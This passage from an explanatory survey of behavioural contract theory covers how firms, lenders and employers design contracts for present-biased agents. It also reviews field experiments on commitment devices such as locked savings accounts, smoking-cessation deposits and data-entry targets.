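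Efficiency also doesn't determine who gets the gains. If a single firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outcome over a long horizon is still efficient, but the naive agent ends up with less than if it had not signed. Over a short horizon, a right to walk away from the contract can help a strongly biased agent, because firms will not lend to someone who can leave, so the agent does not reach the last period in debt. Over a long horizon, this right cannot raise the agent's welfare.

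### Three cases where the loss remains

The competitive baseline in the example would cost the firm 29/9, over three times the agent's income, so a firm can risk promising it only if it is sure of the agent's β. If the firm cannot tell a biased agent from an unbiased one, the unbiased agent would sign the contract meant for the biased one and actually take the baseline. To deter this, firms make the contracts for more biased agents less attractive to patient ones, which leaves the biased agents saving too little however long the contract lasts. Uncertainty about β̂ does not cause this problem, because the naive agent's contract is the same at every β̂ above β, and a sophisticated agent avoids that contract, foreseeing that it would take the alternative.

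The firm must also be the agent's only source of credit. Someone with several credit cards would plan to take the baseline and borrow elsewhere to get through period 2, so the baseline would no longer require enough sacrifice. Gottlieb and Zhang show that firms must then break even on the baseline as well as on the alternative. The agent can save and borrow freely, but has no commitment and still forecasts its own behavior wrongly.

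The conclusion reverses when the contract concerns effort. An agent must finish a fixed amount of work by a deadline, and the firm offers a baseline in which the agent does a lot next period and nothing afterwards. Each period, the agent puts off part of the work, still expecting to finish in the next one. It ends up working like a time-consistent agent with a discount factor of βδ per period, so its short-run impatience applies throughout the schedule.

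The difference comes from which part of the baseline reaches its limit. With consumption, the next period's amount cannot fall below zero, but the firm can promise any amount later. With effort, the later amount cannot fall below zero, so the firm cannot keep increasing the distant reward and must instead increase the effort due next period, which has no upper limit.

Suppose the daily cost of working e hours is e², β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and the agent has three days to do seven hours of work. An unbiased agent works 2.33 hours a day. A sophisticated agent that can commit works 1.4, 2.8 and 2.8 hours. The naive agent works one hour on the first day and expects to finish with about 3.5 hours on the second, because the baseline would excuse it from the rest. It actually works 1, 2 and 4 hours. A longer deadline widens the gap between the naive and sophisticated agents. Over ten days, the naive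 agent leaves just over half of the work to the last day and bears 3.3 times the lowest possible cost, while the sophisticated agent's cost is only 2.5 percent above the minimum.

### Cheap loans with large penalties

Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrower receives an amount c and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x imposes a burden k(x), which rises faster as x grows. At signing, the borrower cares about c − k(q) − k(r). β discounts none of these terms, because the loan pays for something the borrower will enjoy later, such as a house or a durable good. In period 1, however, the borrower minimises k(q) + βk(r). Lenders compete and face an interest rate of zero.

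A sophisticated borrower signs a contract with a single repayment plan. The marginal burden is 1 in both periods, which is the best outcome under long-run preferences. A borrower who is even slightly too optimistic signs a contract with a cheap baseline that requires one large early repayment and nothing later. In period 1 the borrower defers part of that repayment and pays heavily for doing so. The marginal burden is then 1 in period 1 and 1/β in period 2.

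With k(x) = x²/2 and β = 1/2, this gives:

| Borrower | Borrows | Expects to repay | Repays | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 2 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1 |
| Partially or fully naive | 3 | 1.73, then 0 | 1, then 2 | 0.5 |

The naive borrower defers repaying 0.73 and owes 2 in the next period as a result. They also borrow 50% more than the sophisticated borrower, because the loan looks cheap given the repayments they expect. Lenders ultimately earn nothing from this, because competition makes them return the later penalty to borrowers as a larger loan.

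The outcome is the same at β̂ = 0.51 as at β̂ = 1, so the payoff drops abruptly as soon as the borrower is slightly naive. The size of the drop depends on β, and at β = 0.8 the naive borrower's payoff is about 0.97, a loss of only 3 percent.

The drop also depends on how sure the borrower is. Heidhues and Kőszegi extend the model to borrowers who are uncertain about their future β, and find that the loss grows with the probability a borrower gives to values above the true one. If that probability is one half, the payoff in the example is 0.94 instead of 0.5. A borrower who is right on average can therefore still lose, though much less than one who is certain of too high a value. A borrower who underestimates their self-control does not lose, because they dislike the option to defer and no lender gains by including it.

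A longer loan does not necessarily reduce the harm, despite Gottlieb and Zhang's theorem. If the borrower makes three repayments and none can be negative, the same substitution as before gives marginal burdens of 1, 1/β and 1/β². In the example, the borrower would repay 1, 2 and 4, the same numbers as the hours of work above. The loss vanishes only when the lender can promise to pay the borrower large sums later, and ordinary loans don't include that promise.

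### Banning disproportionate penalties

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose a rule under which borrowers can defer any amount at one interest rate, so that deferring a little costs only a little. A sophisticated borrower loses nothing from this rule when lenders know β, because a rate of 1/β exactly cancels the bias and the borrower repays 1 and 1 as before. Offered the same loan, a borrower with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51 would expect to repay about 1.007 and 0.987 but would actually repay 1 and 1, so under this rule a small error about one's own bias causes only a small error in predicting repayments.

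The benefit is certain only for borrowers who are nearly sophisticated. Very naive borrowers may still borrow far too much, so for them the rule may also need an interest cap. The cap would hurt strongly biased borrowers who know their bias and want a high rate to discipline themselves.

The ban also hurts sophisticated borrowers if lenders cannot observe β. Sophisticated and naive borrowers with the same β̂ then sign the same contract, and the penalties that naive borrowers pay subsidise the sophisticated ones, who repay early. The ban reduces this subsidy. Total welfare still rises if the naive borrowers are not too naive, but every borrower would vote against the ban at signing because each expects to repay early.

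The United States adopted similar rules. In 2008 the Federal Reserve restricted prepayment penalties on high-interest mortgages. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 barred card issuers from charging interest on any part of a balance repaid within the grace period, and required penalty fees to be proportionate to the violation. Opponents said such rules would reduce lending. Lending does fall in the model, but this is a benefit because naive borrowers were borrowing too much. However, the model leaves out default, and Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that it does not convincingly explain why many prime mortgages have simple terms and little or no prepayment penalty.

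### Sorting customers by their naivety

A firm can also let customers reveal how naive they are by their choice of contract. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) studies a monopolist whose customers all change their tastes after signing. A customer's naivety is the probability, θ, that they assign to keeping their present tastes, so θ is 0 for a fully sophisticated customer and 1 for a fully naive one.

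In one casino example, a visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6 for it. After one game, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a choice between paying $6 a game and getting the first game free, with the option to buy ten more for $49.99. The naive visitor takes the free game, expecting to stop there, but then buys the other ten. The sophisticated visitor foresees that they would buy the ten games, so they choose to pay $6 a game, a price at which they will stop after one.

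When customers differ in how naive they are, the monopolist's most profitable menu divides them at a cut-off. Those below it all choose the same contract, which commits them to what they want at signing, while each customer above it chooses a contract that charges more for their actual behaviour than they would have agreed to pay at signing. Eliaz and Spiegler call such a contract exploitative and describe it as speculation, because the firm and the customer each expect to gain from the other's mistake about what the customer will do. The firm never earns less from a more naive customer than from a less naive one.

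Their credit card example shows how this works. At signing, a customer values the first half-unit of spending fully and any further spending at half price. Later, they value all of it fully. Credit costs the issuer 0.6 per unit, and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best menu then has two cards:

- One card charges 0.5 for half a unit and a prohibitive rate beyond that. The 60 percent of customers with θ below 0.6 take it, spend half a unit, and earn the issuer 0.2 each.
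- The other card charges 0.4 for half a unit and 0.9 for a whole one. The remaining 40 percent take it for its low initial rate, spend a whole unit, and earn the issuer 0.3 each. At signing, they valued that much spending at only 0.75.

A firm that price discriminates usually has to give keen buyers a discount so that they do not pretend to be reluctant ones. Here the firm does not have to pay naive customers to stay away from the commitment contract, because they see no use for it. It therefore has no reason to exclude sophisticated customers.

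Slight naivety is harmless in this model because a slightly naive customer thinks their tastes will very likely change. It is harmful in the loan model, where a partially naive borrower assigns zero probability to the tastes they will actually have. The two models are opposite extremes, and most people's uncertainty probably lies between them.

### When the firm already knows who is naive

A firm that can identify naive customers from their data doesn't need a menu to sort them. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a monopoly bank that charges an account fee and a fee per dollar of overdraft. Half of its customers are naive and overdraw by $2 more than they intended, which brings them no benefit. If the bank must charge everyone the same fees, it sets the overdraft fee at $1 per dollar. A higher fee would earn more from the mistakes, but it would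 also discourage useful overdrafts and so make the account worth less to everyone. If the bank knows who is naive, it charges them $2 per dollar of overdraft and charges the others no overdraft fee. Each naive customer's loss rises from $2 to $4, and the average gain per customer, including the bank's profit, falls from $4.50 to $4.

If heavy users simply valued overdrafts more, better information would make trade more efficient, because the bank could collect that value through the account fee and drop the overdraft fee. But naive customers will not pay a higher account fee for overdrafts they do not expect to make. Competition does not help, because banks do not compete over a charge customers fail to foresee.

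Discrimination based on customers' naivety never benefits everyone, but whether it lowers total welfare depends on whose trades the exploitation distorts. If only sophisticated customers behave wastefully, for example by cutting useful calls to avoid a mobile phone charge, perfect information about naivety removes the waste. If the firm only sells useless extras to naive customers, the information does not change total welfare. In the credit market, overlending affects both groups, and discrimination lowers welfare under a mild condition on preferences.

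### Contracts that only seem exploitative

A harsh penalty is poor evidence that a contract is exploitative. In the credit card example, the card with the prohibitive rate protects its users, while the card with the milder rates exploits them. Whether a contract counts as exploitative also depends on which self judges it. When spending, the naive customer values a whole unit at 1 and pays 0.9, so their later self gains 0.1, while the sophisticated customer's later self gains nothing. Even the exploitative-looking menu in Gottlieb and Zhang's example gives the naive agent nearly the best possible outcome if many firms compete and the contract is long and exclusive.

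A more fundamental objection is that similar contracts can arise without time inconsistency. Heidhues and Kőszegi had considered and rejected this in 2010. They argued that if borrowers are rational but do not yet know how hard early repayment will be, the best loan should be expensive for those who repay early and cheap to reschedule, like a flexible airline ticket. Real credit cards and subprime mortgages have the opposite terms.

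Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, obtain the real pattern from rational borrowers by letting patience vary instead of the burden of repayment. Their agent knows that it will draw a new discount factor each period. At signing, it wants more consumption in the cases where it turns out to be patient, because it will then care more about everything that follows. A contract can provide this only if an impatient agent has no reason to pretend to be patient, so the contract delivers the extra consumption late. An agent that wants to consume early gets worse terms. In one three-period example with correct beliefs and two possible discount factors, 0.5 and 1, choosing earlier consumption reduces the present value of what the agent will receive by 13 percent.

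A regulator cannot make this agent better off if the agent's beliefs are correct. Of all contracts that break even and leave the agent free to conceal its patience, this one already gives it the highest expected payoff. The agent understands when it signs that the penalty is part of what it gives up for better terms in the cases where it is patient.

Chatterjee and Garrett also study an agent that overestimates how often it will be patient, with Gottlieb and Zhang's fully naive agent as a limiting case. They judge welfare by the discount factor that the agent actually draws. By that standard, consumption comes too late, and the welfare loss can persist however long the contract lasts. In the three-period example, the choice of standard determines whether the competitive menu makes the agent consume too early or too late. The agent consumes about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. This is too early under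 long-run preferences, which call for a third in each period. But if the agent's true preference is to halve the weight of each successive period, it should consume about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, so the same contract makes it wait too long.

Their result makes penalties weaker evidence of naivety, but some evidence still favours naivety. When agents predict their own behaviour correctly and there are many possible degrees of patience, a slightly less patient agent gets only slightly worse terms. Misprediction therefore better explains a credit card that charges interest on every purchase because the customer left one dollar unpaid. Correct beliefs also cannot explain why the US consumers surveyed by Andre and colleagues carried out so few of their planned switches.

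Wrong forecasts alone do not settle the welfare question, since agents with time-consistent preferences and present-biased agents can both make them. An agent that knows it is present-biased may pay to have a later option removed, whereas a time-consistent agent gains nothing by giving up the option unless it gets better terms in return. A fully naive agent would not pay either, so willingness to pay can only identify present-biased agents with some awareness of their bias.

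## How should a present-biased worker be paid?

Unlike gym members and borrowers, who buy something, employees sell effort. They usually work before they are paid, so present bias weakens their incentive to work. The models in this section assume that workers enjoy pay when it arrives. Suppose that β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and that a worker needs at least 8 in same-day pay to make a task worthwhile. If the pay comes in the next period, the worker needs at least 16. An employer who can see the work can avoid this problem by paying promptly, which on a long task means paying at milestones. Prompt payment isn't enough when the worker must also choose a good day for the task and the employer cannot tell which days are good.

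### Deadlines and rising penalties

In *Incentives for Procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin study an employer who loses money every day a task remains undone. The effort the task takes varies from day to day, so the worker should sometimes wait. An unbiased worker chooses correctly if the employer deducts from their pay exactly what each day of delay costs the firm, and the employer does not need to know how hard the task is. A naive worker needs a larger deduction, and the right size depends on the task.

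Suppose delay costs the employer 2 a day, and deductions come out of later pay, so a naive worker with β = 1/2 counts them at half their value. Nine workers in ten have an easy task, which costs them 4 on a good day and 10 on a bad one. Good and bad days are equally likely. The tenth worker has a hard task, which costs 20 every day. Only the worker knows which task they have.

With a deduction of 3 a day, workers with the easy task do it on the first good day, as they should. The worker with the hard task compares 20 today with half of 23 and puts it off forever. No fixed deduction suits both kinds of worker, because one large enough to get the hard task done at once, 20 or more, would also push the others into working on bad days.

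A deduction that rises with delay works better than a constant one. If the employer deducts 3 for each of the first two days and 21 for each day after that, three quarters of the workers with easy tasks finish on a good day within the first two days, and everyone else finishes on the third. The average loss per worker, compared with ideal timing, is about 0.63, against 0.90 if the deduction is 21 from the start. A short delay probably means the worker had a bad day, while a long one is more often due to procrastination, since hard tasks grow from 10 percent of the unfinished work to 31 percent in two days.

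O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the best incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more as time passes, with a deadline as an extreme case. An employer who knows how hard each task is doesn't need a deadline, because a suitable fixed daily deduction works for each worker. A deadline also matters less for sophisticated workers. With a deduction of 3 a day, a sophisticated worker would put off the hard task for at most six days, because they foresee how long the next delay would last. Naive workers need the deadline most but see no use for it, although some workers do choose contracts that penalise them.

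### The career that the worker never starts

The employer in that example only wanted to counter the bias, but the firm in *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) wants to profit from it. The firm can see effort and could pay for it in the same period, but it earns more by offering a naive worker a choice of two contracts for the future. The virtual contract, which the worker plans to take up, starts with a probation period of low pay or extra work and pays very well afterwards. The real contract is the ordinary job in which the worker actually remains. These correspond to the baseline and alternative options in the loan model.

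Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues (2023), in *When Protection Becomes Exploitation*, give exact wages for a three-period version. Suppose efficient effort produces 16 per period and costs the worker 8. The worker could get 4 elsewhere, so 12 is the least an unbiased worker would accept. Firing the worker costs the firm 4. As before, β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

| Period | Pay of a sophisticated worker | Pay that a naive worker expects | Pay that a naive worker receives |
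|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

After the cost of effort, the career leaves the worker with 0 in period 2 and 12 in period 3. The ordinary job leaves 4 in each. In period 1 both later periods have the same weight, so the career looks better, 12 to 8. That expected gain of 4 counts for 2 today, so the worker accepts a first wage of 10 instead of 12. In period 2, period 3 counts for half, so both options are worth 6. The worker stays in the ordinary job (an extra cent would break the tie), and the firm never pays the 20.

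In general, the firm can cut the first wage by

β(1 − β)(S + K),

where S is the surplus per period, here 16 − 8 − 4 = 4, and K is the cost of firing. The cut is largest at β = 1/2. A worker with a β near 1 almost keeps to the plan, and one with a β near 0 cares too little about the future to give up much for it. The degree of naivety makes no difference, because the same contract works at any β̂ above β.

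A sophisticated worker earns 12 throughout, as an unbiased one would. Because the worker gives later wages only half weight, the firm might want to pay more of the wages earlier, but the worker would then take the money and leave.

### Wage floors, firing costs and the end of a career

A minimum wage does not help the naive worker in this model. If the law requires a wage of 12, the firm demands more effort in the first period, which raises the worker's effort cost from 8 to 10 and leaves the worker exactly as badly off as before. If the cost of effort is e²/2 and each unit of effort produces 4, the extra effort adds only about 1.9 to output but costs 2, so it is wasteful. The firm bears that loss, but still prefers it to leaving the worker better off.

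Limited liability, a rule that pay cannot be negative, has the same effect in the 2017 model, where employment has no fixed end. With the same surplus of 4, no firing cost and δ = 0.95, the firm would like to cut pay by about 18 per period, from 12 to −6. If pay can't go below zero, the firm pays nothing and demands effort that costs 14. The worker then works harder than an unbiased one, despite procrastinating about the career the whole time. This case is extreme because it requires someone who works unpaid for years and still expects to start the career next period. Englmaier and colleagues show that learning would not end the exploitation unless the worker learned the true β exactly, but they assume that the worker remains certain of a wrong value in the meantime.

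Exploitation declines as retirement approaches, because the firm has fewer well-paid years left to promise. Over ten periods, with δ = 1 and no firing cost, the worker earns 4 in the first period, 5 in the second, and so on up to 12 in the ninth and tenth, although their output never changes. The worker gets full pay in the last two periods because the firm needs two later periods to exploit them, one for probation and one for the reward. Older workers do tend to earn more relative to what they produce, but models in which young people work hard to build a reputation predict a similar pattern without present bias.

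Higher firing costs hurt the naive worker. A firm can credibly promise a wage above output only until firing the worker would be cheaper, so the promised wage in the table stops at 20, which is the output of 16 plus the firing cost K of 4. Each extra unit of K raises that limit by 1 and lowers the first wage by 0.25.

Englmaier and colleagues compare this prediction with Leonardi and Pica's study of a 1990 Italian reform that raised firing costs for firms with up to 15 employees. Wages fell slightly, mostly for workers under 30 and those who had just changed jobs. One rival explanation is that new workers accept lower wages at first in exchange for job security that will later let them bargain for more. If so, the wages of existing staff should have risen, but they did not. The timing therefore fits the naive model better than this explanation, but nobody measured the workers' present bias,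 and other frictions in the Italian labour market could have produced the same pattern.

Experiments tend to find a stronger present bias for effort than for money, which strengthens the argument in the 2017 model. A worker who discounts only effort gives the promised salary nearly full weight, so the firm can take more from the worker in exchange for it.

### When naive workers earn more

All of this requires a firm that can commit to wages years ahead. Fahn and Seibel (2019), in *Inconsistent time preferences and on-the-job search*, assume that it can't, and they reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the firm makes a new offer each period. The worker can look for a better job only while employed, so a job has a benefit besides pay, and the firm takes advantage of this by paying less than the worker would otherwise accept.

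Suppose a better offer is worth 800 to a worker, and getting one next period with probability s requires search that costs the worker 500s² now. Employment lasts at most three periods, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. In period 2, a biased worker chooses s = 0.4. The search costs 80 and brings an expected 320 next period, which the worker values at only 160 because β = 1/2. The worker therefore values the chance to search at 160 − 80 = 80, and the firm can cut pay by that amount.

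In period 1, a sophisticated worker foresees that the next period will cost 160 in search and lost pay and bring 320. Viewed a period ahead, that is a good deal, so they accept a larger pay cut today, of 131, to keep the job. A naive worker expects to search without bias next period, at s = 0.8, and expects the firm to take the whole net gain of 320 through lower pay. They therefore see no reason to value the job's second period and accept a cut of only 80.

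| Worker | Pay cut, period 1 | Pay cut, period 2 | Search in period 1 | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 320 | 320 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 131 | 80 | 0.32 | 182 |
| Naive | 80 | 80 | 0.40 | 256 |

The naive worker is too pessimistic about future pay here, which protects them, but too optimistic about it in the career model. The difference arises because a firm that cannot commit to future pay cannot promise an attractive career. In the earlier example, though, removing commitment would only make naive and sophisticated workers equal, with both getting 12 each period. For the naive worker to do better, the job must also bring a delayed benefit, such as the chance of a better offer.

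The published version, *Present bias in the labor market* (Fahn and Seibel, 2022), extends the result to any effort that makes a future benefit more likely. It also finds that a minimum wage can hurt naive workers and help sophisticated ones. Suppose that, in the example above, a minimum wage limits each pay cut to 100. The sophisticated worker's first cut falls from 131 to 100. The naive worker now expects to lose only 100 next period instead of 320, so the job looks more valuable, and the firm can raise today's cut from 80 to 100.

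### When the employer cannot see effort

An employer often sees only results, which depend partly on luck, a problem economists call moral hazard. The employer has to pay more after a good result, but a risk-averse worker dislikes uncertain pay. For an unbiased worker, the cheapest solution is to spread the reward for today's result over this period and later ones, so that no single payment varies too much.

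Balletta and Immordino (2013), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with a Present Biased Agent*, work out how this changes for a sophisticated worker. Let wⱼ be pay after result j today, and wⱼₖ pay in the next period if result k follows. With result probabilities πᵢ today and πₖ tomorrow, the cheapest contract satisfies

Σₖ πₖ/u′(wⱼₖ) = β/u′(wⱼ) + (1 − β) Σᵢ πᵢ/u′(wᵢ),

where u′ is the marginal utility of pay. The lower β is, the less tomorrow's pay depends on today's result.

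With square-root utility, the condition means that the gap in tomorrow's expected utility between a good and a bad result today must be β times the gap in today's utility. Suppose a good result has to be worth 10 more than a bad one for the worker to exert effort. For an unbiased worker, the gap is 5 today and 5 tomorrow. For a worker with β = 1/2, it is 8 today and 4 tomorrow, and the worker counts that 4 as only 2. This makes the worker's pay riskier, and the employer has to compensate them for the risk. *Repeated Moral Hazard with a Time-Inconsistent Agent* (Yılmaz, 2013) likewise finds that the employer should not smooth a sophisticated worker's rewards over time.

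Present bias also affects whether the worker wants to save or borrow. Under the cheapest contract, an unbiased worker would like to save some of today's pay, which would weaken the incentive to work tomorrow. A strongly biased worker would like to borrow instead. Balletta and Immordino note that the wish to borrow may be less of a problem for the employer, since lenders often refuse such loans.

A naive worker would willingly sign the sophisticated worker's contract, because they overestimate how hard they will work and so how often they will earn the bonus. It is less clear whether the employer can profit from this mistake. *Contracting with a Naïve Time-Inconsistent Agent* (Yılmaz, 2015) finds that an employer who wants high effort gains nothing from naivety. Suppose there is one pay scheme and effort is either high or low. If the scheme motivates the biased worker, the naive worker's forecast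 of working hard is correct, and the employer has no mistake to exploit. Englmaier and colleagues allow a menu of pay schemes and find that the employer can profit from naivety. In their version with hidden effort, only a worker with a good result may start the lucrative career, and the naive worker loses as much as when effort is visible.

The employer can also offer naive and sophisticated workers the same contract. In Balletta and Immordino's model, if the worker is risk-neutral and pay cannot be negative, the employer treats either type as an unbiased worker with a discount factor of βδ. The limit on pay makes the job attractive enough to accept, so the employer no longer has to account for the worker's forecast at signing.

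An employer may even prefer that a naive worker shirks. Englmaier and colleagues describe a model by Gilpatric in which the worker shirks after signing and has to compensate the employer. Suppose that effort costs the worker 8 now, produces 14 for the firm and earns the worker 12 later, and that the worker could get 4 elsewhere. If the worker exerts effort, the firm keeps 2. The contract also charges a shirker 3.9 later. The naive worker expects to work and signs. When the time comes, however, the worker gives later payoffs only half weight, so working is worth −8 + 6 = −2 and shirking is worth −1.95. The worker shirks and the firm collects 3.9. The firm profits even though it can observe the shirking perfectly, because the pay arrives after the effort. Prompt payment would remove the temptation to shirk.

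### Renegotiation

A long-term contract creates incentives only if the parties expect to keep to it, and with present bias they may later want to change it. Renegotiation doesn't protect the naive worker. In the career example, the firm could offer only the virtual contract, with wages of 10, 8 and 20, and then in period 2 propose 12 and 12 for the two remaining periods. The worker would accept, and the outcome would be the same as with the menu. A sophisticated worker would foresee trading away later pay in this way and refuse the low first wage.

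If both sides are sophisticated, renegotiation is less damaging than one might expect. In *Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency*, Cetemen, Feng and Urgun (2022) let an employer propose new terms at any time, with the old contract staying in force if the worker refuses. The worker's effort is hidden, and both parties may discount non-exponentially. They find that the worker's inconsistency has much less effect than the employer's. At each moment the employer has to motivate only the worker's current self, by linking pay to current results, much as it would for an unbiased worker.

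An inconsistent employer changes the contract more. Such an employer is plausible, since a board of directors that decides unanimously can act as if it were present-biased even if every member discounts exponentially. If the employer has quasi-hyperbolic preferences and the contract has a final date, the trend in the strength of incentives reverses near the end. With a consistent employer, or with no final date, the strength moves in one direction throughout. Cetemen and colleagues suggest that this reversal could help explain how firms pay chief executives close to retirement.

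Their closed-form examples assume a worker with exponential discounting, so the examples do not show that the worker's bias can be ignored when designing pay. Hernández and Possamaï (2023), in *Time-inconsistent contract theory*, study a sophisticated worker with general discounting and a time-consistent employer. In a well-known model by Holmström and Milgrom, the best contract is a fixed sum plus a share of the final output. Hernández and Possamaï find that a contract of this form is still optimal if the worker discounts utility, but not if the worker derives utility from discounted income. They expect it not to be optimal for most time-inconsistent workers.

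### What differs from consumer contracts

Unlike a lender, an employer cannot be generous to a naive customer at first and collect later, because a worker whose pay falls too low can quit. The employer has to take its gain early, while the promised career still lies ahead, so new and young workers bear the loss. Exclusivity is easier for an employer to get than for a lender, because most people hold one job at a time.

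Competition leads lenders to offer naive borrowers larger loans, whereas a worker with more bargaining power gets higher wages. But in the 2017 model, a naive worker gets less than the share they bargained for unless they have all the bargaining power.

The career contract is more profitable for the firm when the relationship is longer. In the example without firing costs, the worker loses 1 over three periods and 36 over ten. This loss is a transfer to the firm, because the career contract is efficient at any length unless a wage floor binds. In Gottlieb and Zhang's consumer contracts, by contrast, there is an inefficiency, and it shrinks as the contract gets longer.

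The rules that protect borrowers would be hard to apply here. A regulator can cap the penalty for late repayment, but the naive employee pays no penalty and only turns down a demanding promotion. An honest firm may offer the same promotion on the same terms because the later job requires the training.

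## Do people buy commitment devices, and what does that show?

A commitment device lets an agent restrict or penalise its own later choices. An agent will pay for one only if it expects to misbehave without it. In the gym example with β = 1/2, any fine above 1 for going home is enough to get the sophisticated agent to exercise. Joining is then worth 6 at the start, so the agent would pay up to 6 for the arrangement. An agent with β̂ above 8/15, including the fully naive one, would pay nothing. Many economists have therefore taken demand for commitment as evidence that people are present-biased and know it.

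An agent that is only partly aware of its bias may buy a commitment that is too weak. If β = 0.4, exercising is worth −16 + 12 = −4 on the day, so only a forfeit above 4 will get the agent to exercise. The table shows what the agent does and its long-run payoff.

| Perceived bias β̂ | No forfeit available | Offered a forfeit of 2 | Offered a forfeit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (sophisticated) | Stays home: 0 | Declines, stays home: 0 | Signs, exercises: 13 |
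| 0.5 (partially naive) | Stays home: 0 | Signs, goes home, pays: −3 | Signs, exercises: 13 |
| 1 (naive) | Joins, goes home: −1 | Declines, joins, goes home: −1 | Declines, joins, goes home: −1 |

The agent with β̂ = 0.5 thinks that either forfeit would get it to exercise, so it expects to pay neither. If there is any chance that illness will keep it at home, it prefers the smaller forfeit, which does not get it to exercise. It ends up worse off than with no commitment on offer, and worse off than the fully naive agent.

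### Savings, cigarettes and data entry

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 current and former clients an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so a time-consistent saver had no obvious reason to want it, but 202 people (28 percent) opened one.

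After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of what clients held beforehand. The bank also visited a third group just to encourage saving. The average gain over that group was 288 pesos and was not statistically significant, although the account raised the share of people whose savings grew. Half of those who opened an account never made a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within the year.

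Before the offer, the researchers asked clients hypothetical questions, such as whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 250 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 250 in seven. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. For men, the difference was small and not significant. The result for women links commitment to present bias, but both this result and the 411-peso gain are significant only at the 10 percent level.

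A locked account also keeps money away from relatives. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that wives were hiding money from husbands, since married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open the account. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some clients may therefore have wanted to keep money from their families as well as to limit their own spending.

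Family conflict is less likely to explain why smokers would make a deposit that they lose if they smoke. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers in the Philippines, and the same bank offered 781 of them such a deposit. Clients paid money in for six months and got it back only if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. Otherwise the bank gave the money to charity. Eighty-three people (11 percent) signed up, and their balances averaged 553 pesos by the end, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes.

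After a year, the bank again tested everyone it could find, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the programme, including those who refused, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges depend on how one counts people who did not take the test. This is a large effect given how few people joined. Bank staff also visited most clients weekly to collect deposits, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from these visits rather than from the money at stake.

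But 66 percent of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Before the offer, 74 percent of the people who later signed had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined. This is consistent with signers knowing they needed help but underestimating how much, though they may simply have had a stronger desire to quit. Giné and colleagues note that a failed attempt may make later success more likely, and that those who failed had deposited less than those who passed.

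The evidence from paid work is harder to dismiss. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) report a 13-month experiment at an Indian data entry firm. The sample was 102 employees, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. Workers earned a piece rate for each accurate field. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate if they met it and half that rate on everything they had done if they missed it. Economists call such a contract dominated because it could lower a worker's pay but never raise it. Workers still chose one 36 percent of the time, and it raised their output by 6 percent, as much as an 18 percent increase in the piece rate would have.

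Kaur and colleagues also measured self-control independently. The firm paid each worker weekly, on a randomly assigned day, and workers produced 8 percent more on payday than at the start of their pay week. An exponential discounter would have to discount by 4 percent a day to behave like this, which is as implausible as the daily impatience in O'Donoghue and Rabin's arithmetic. Workers with above-average payday effects were 49 percent more likely to choose a target. This gap grew with experience, reaching 20 percentage points after two months, which suggests that workers tried the targets and kept using them if they helped.

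One result did not fit the prediction that workers would want a target more when choosing it the evening before, when the effort is further away. They chose targets about equally often in the evening and in the morning. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers did not yet know in the evening how slow the network or their commute would be. When this uncertainty was low, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the payday result.

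### Penalties too small to work

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested whether people choose penalties large enough to change their behaviour. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and helped each of them plan for a coming expense. She then offered a random half an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for default. Clients chose the size of the penalty, which went to charity. Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account signed up. By the date of the expense, about 130 days later on average, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with savings of 27 pesos in the control group.

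Most clients lost money, which the average doesn't show. Fifty-five percent defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after opening the account, and most other clients completed their plan. If bad luck were the main cause, more people would have stopped partway through. John thinks many clients chose penalties that were too small, as the agent with β̂ = 0.5 did when it accepted a forfeit of 2.

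She also estimated how well people knew their own bias by combining a test for time inconsistency with how much temptation they reported. Among people with the same degree of inconsistency, the more self-aware were less likely to sign, but when they did sign, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. The sophisticated agent in the table above behaves similarly, declining the forfeit of 2 and accepting the forfeit of 5. John considers other explanations, including overoptimism about income, household conflict and persuasive marketers. Her measure of self-awareness is also only a proxy.

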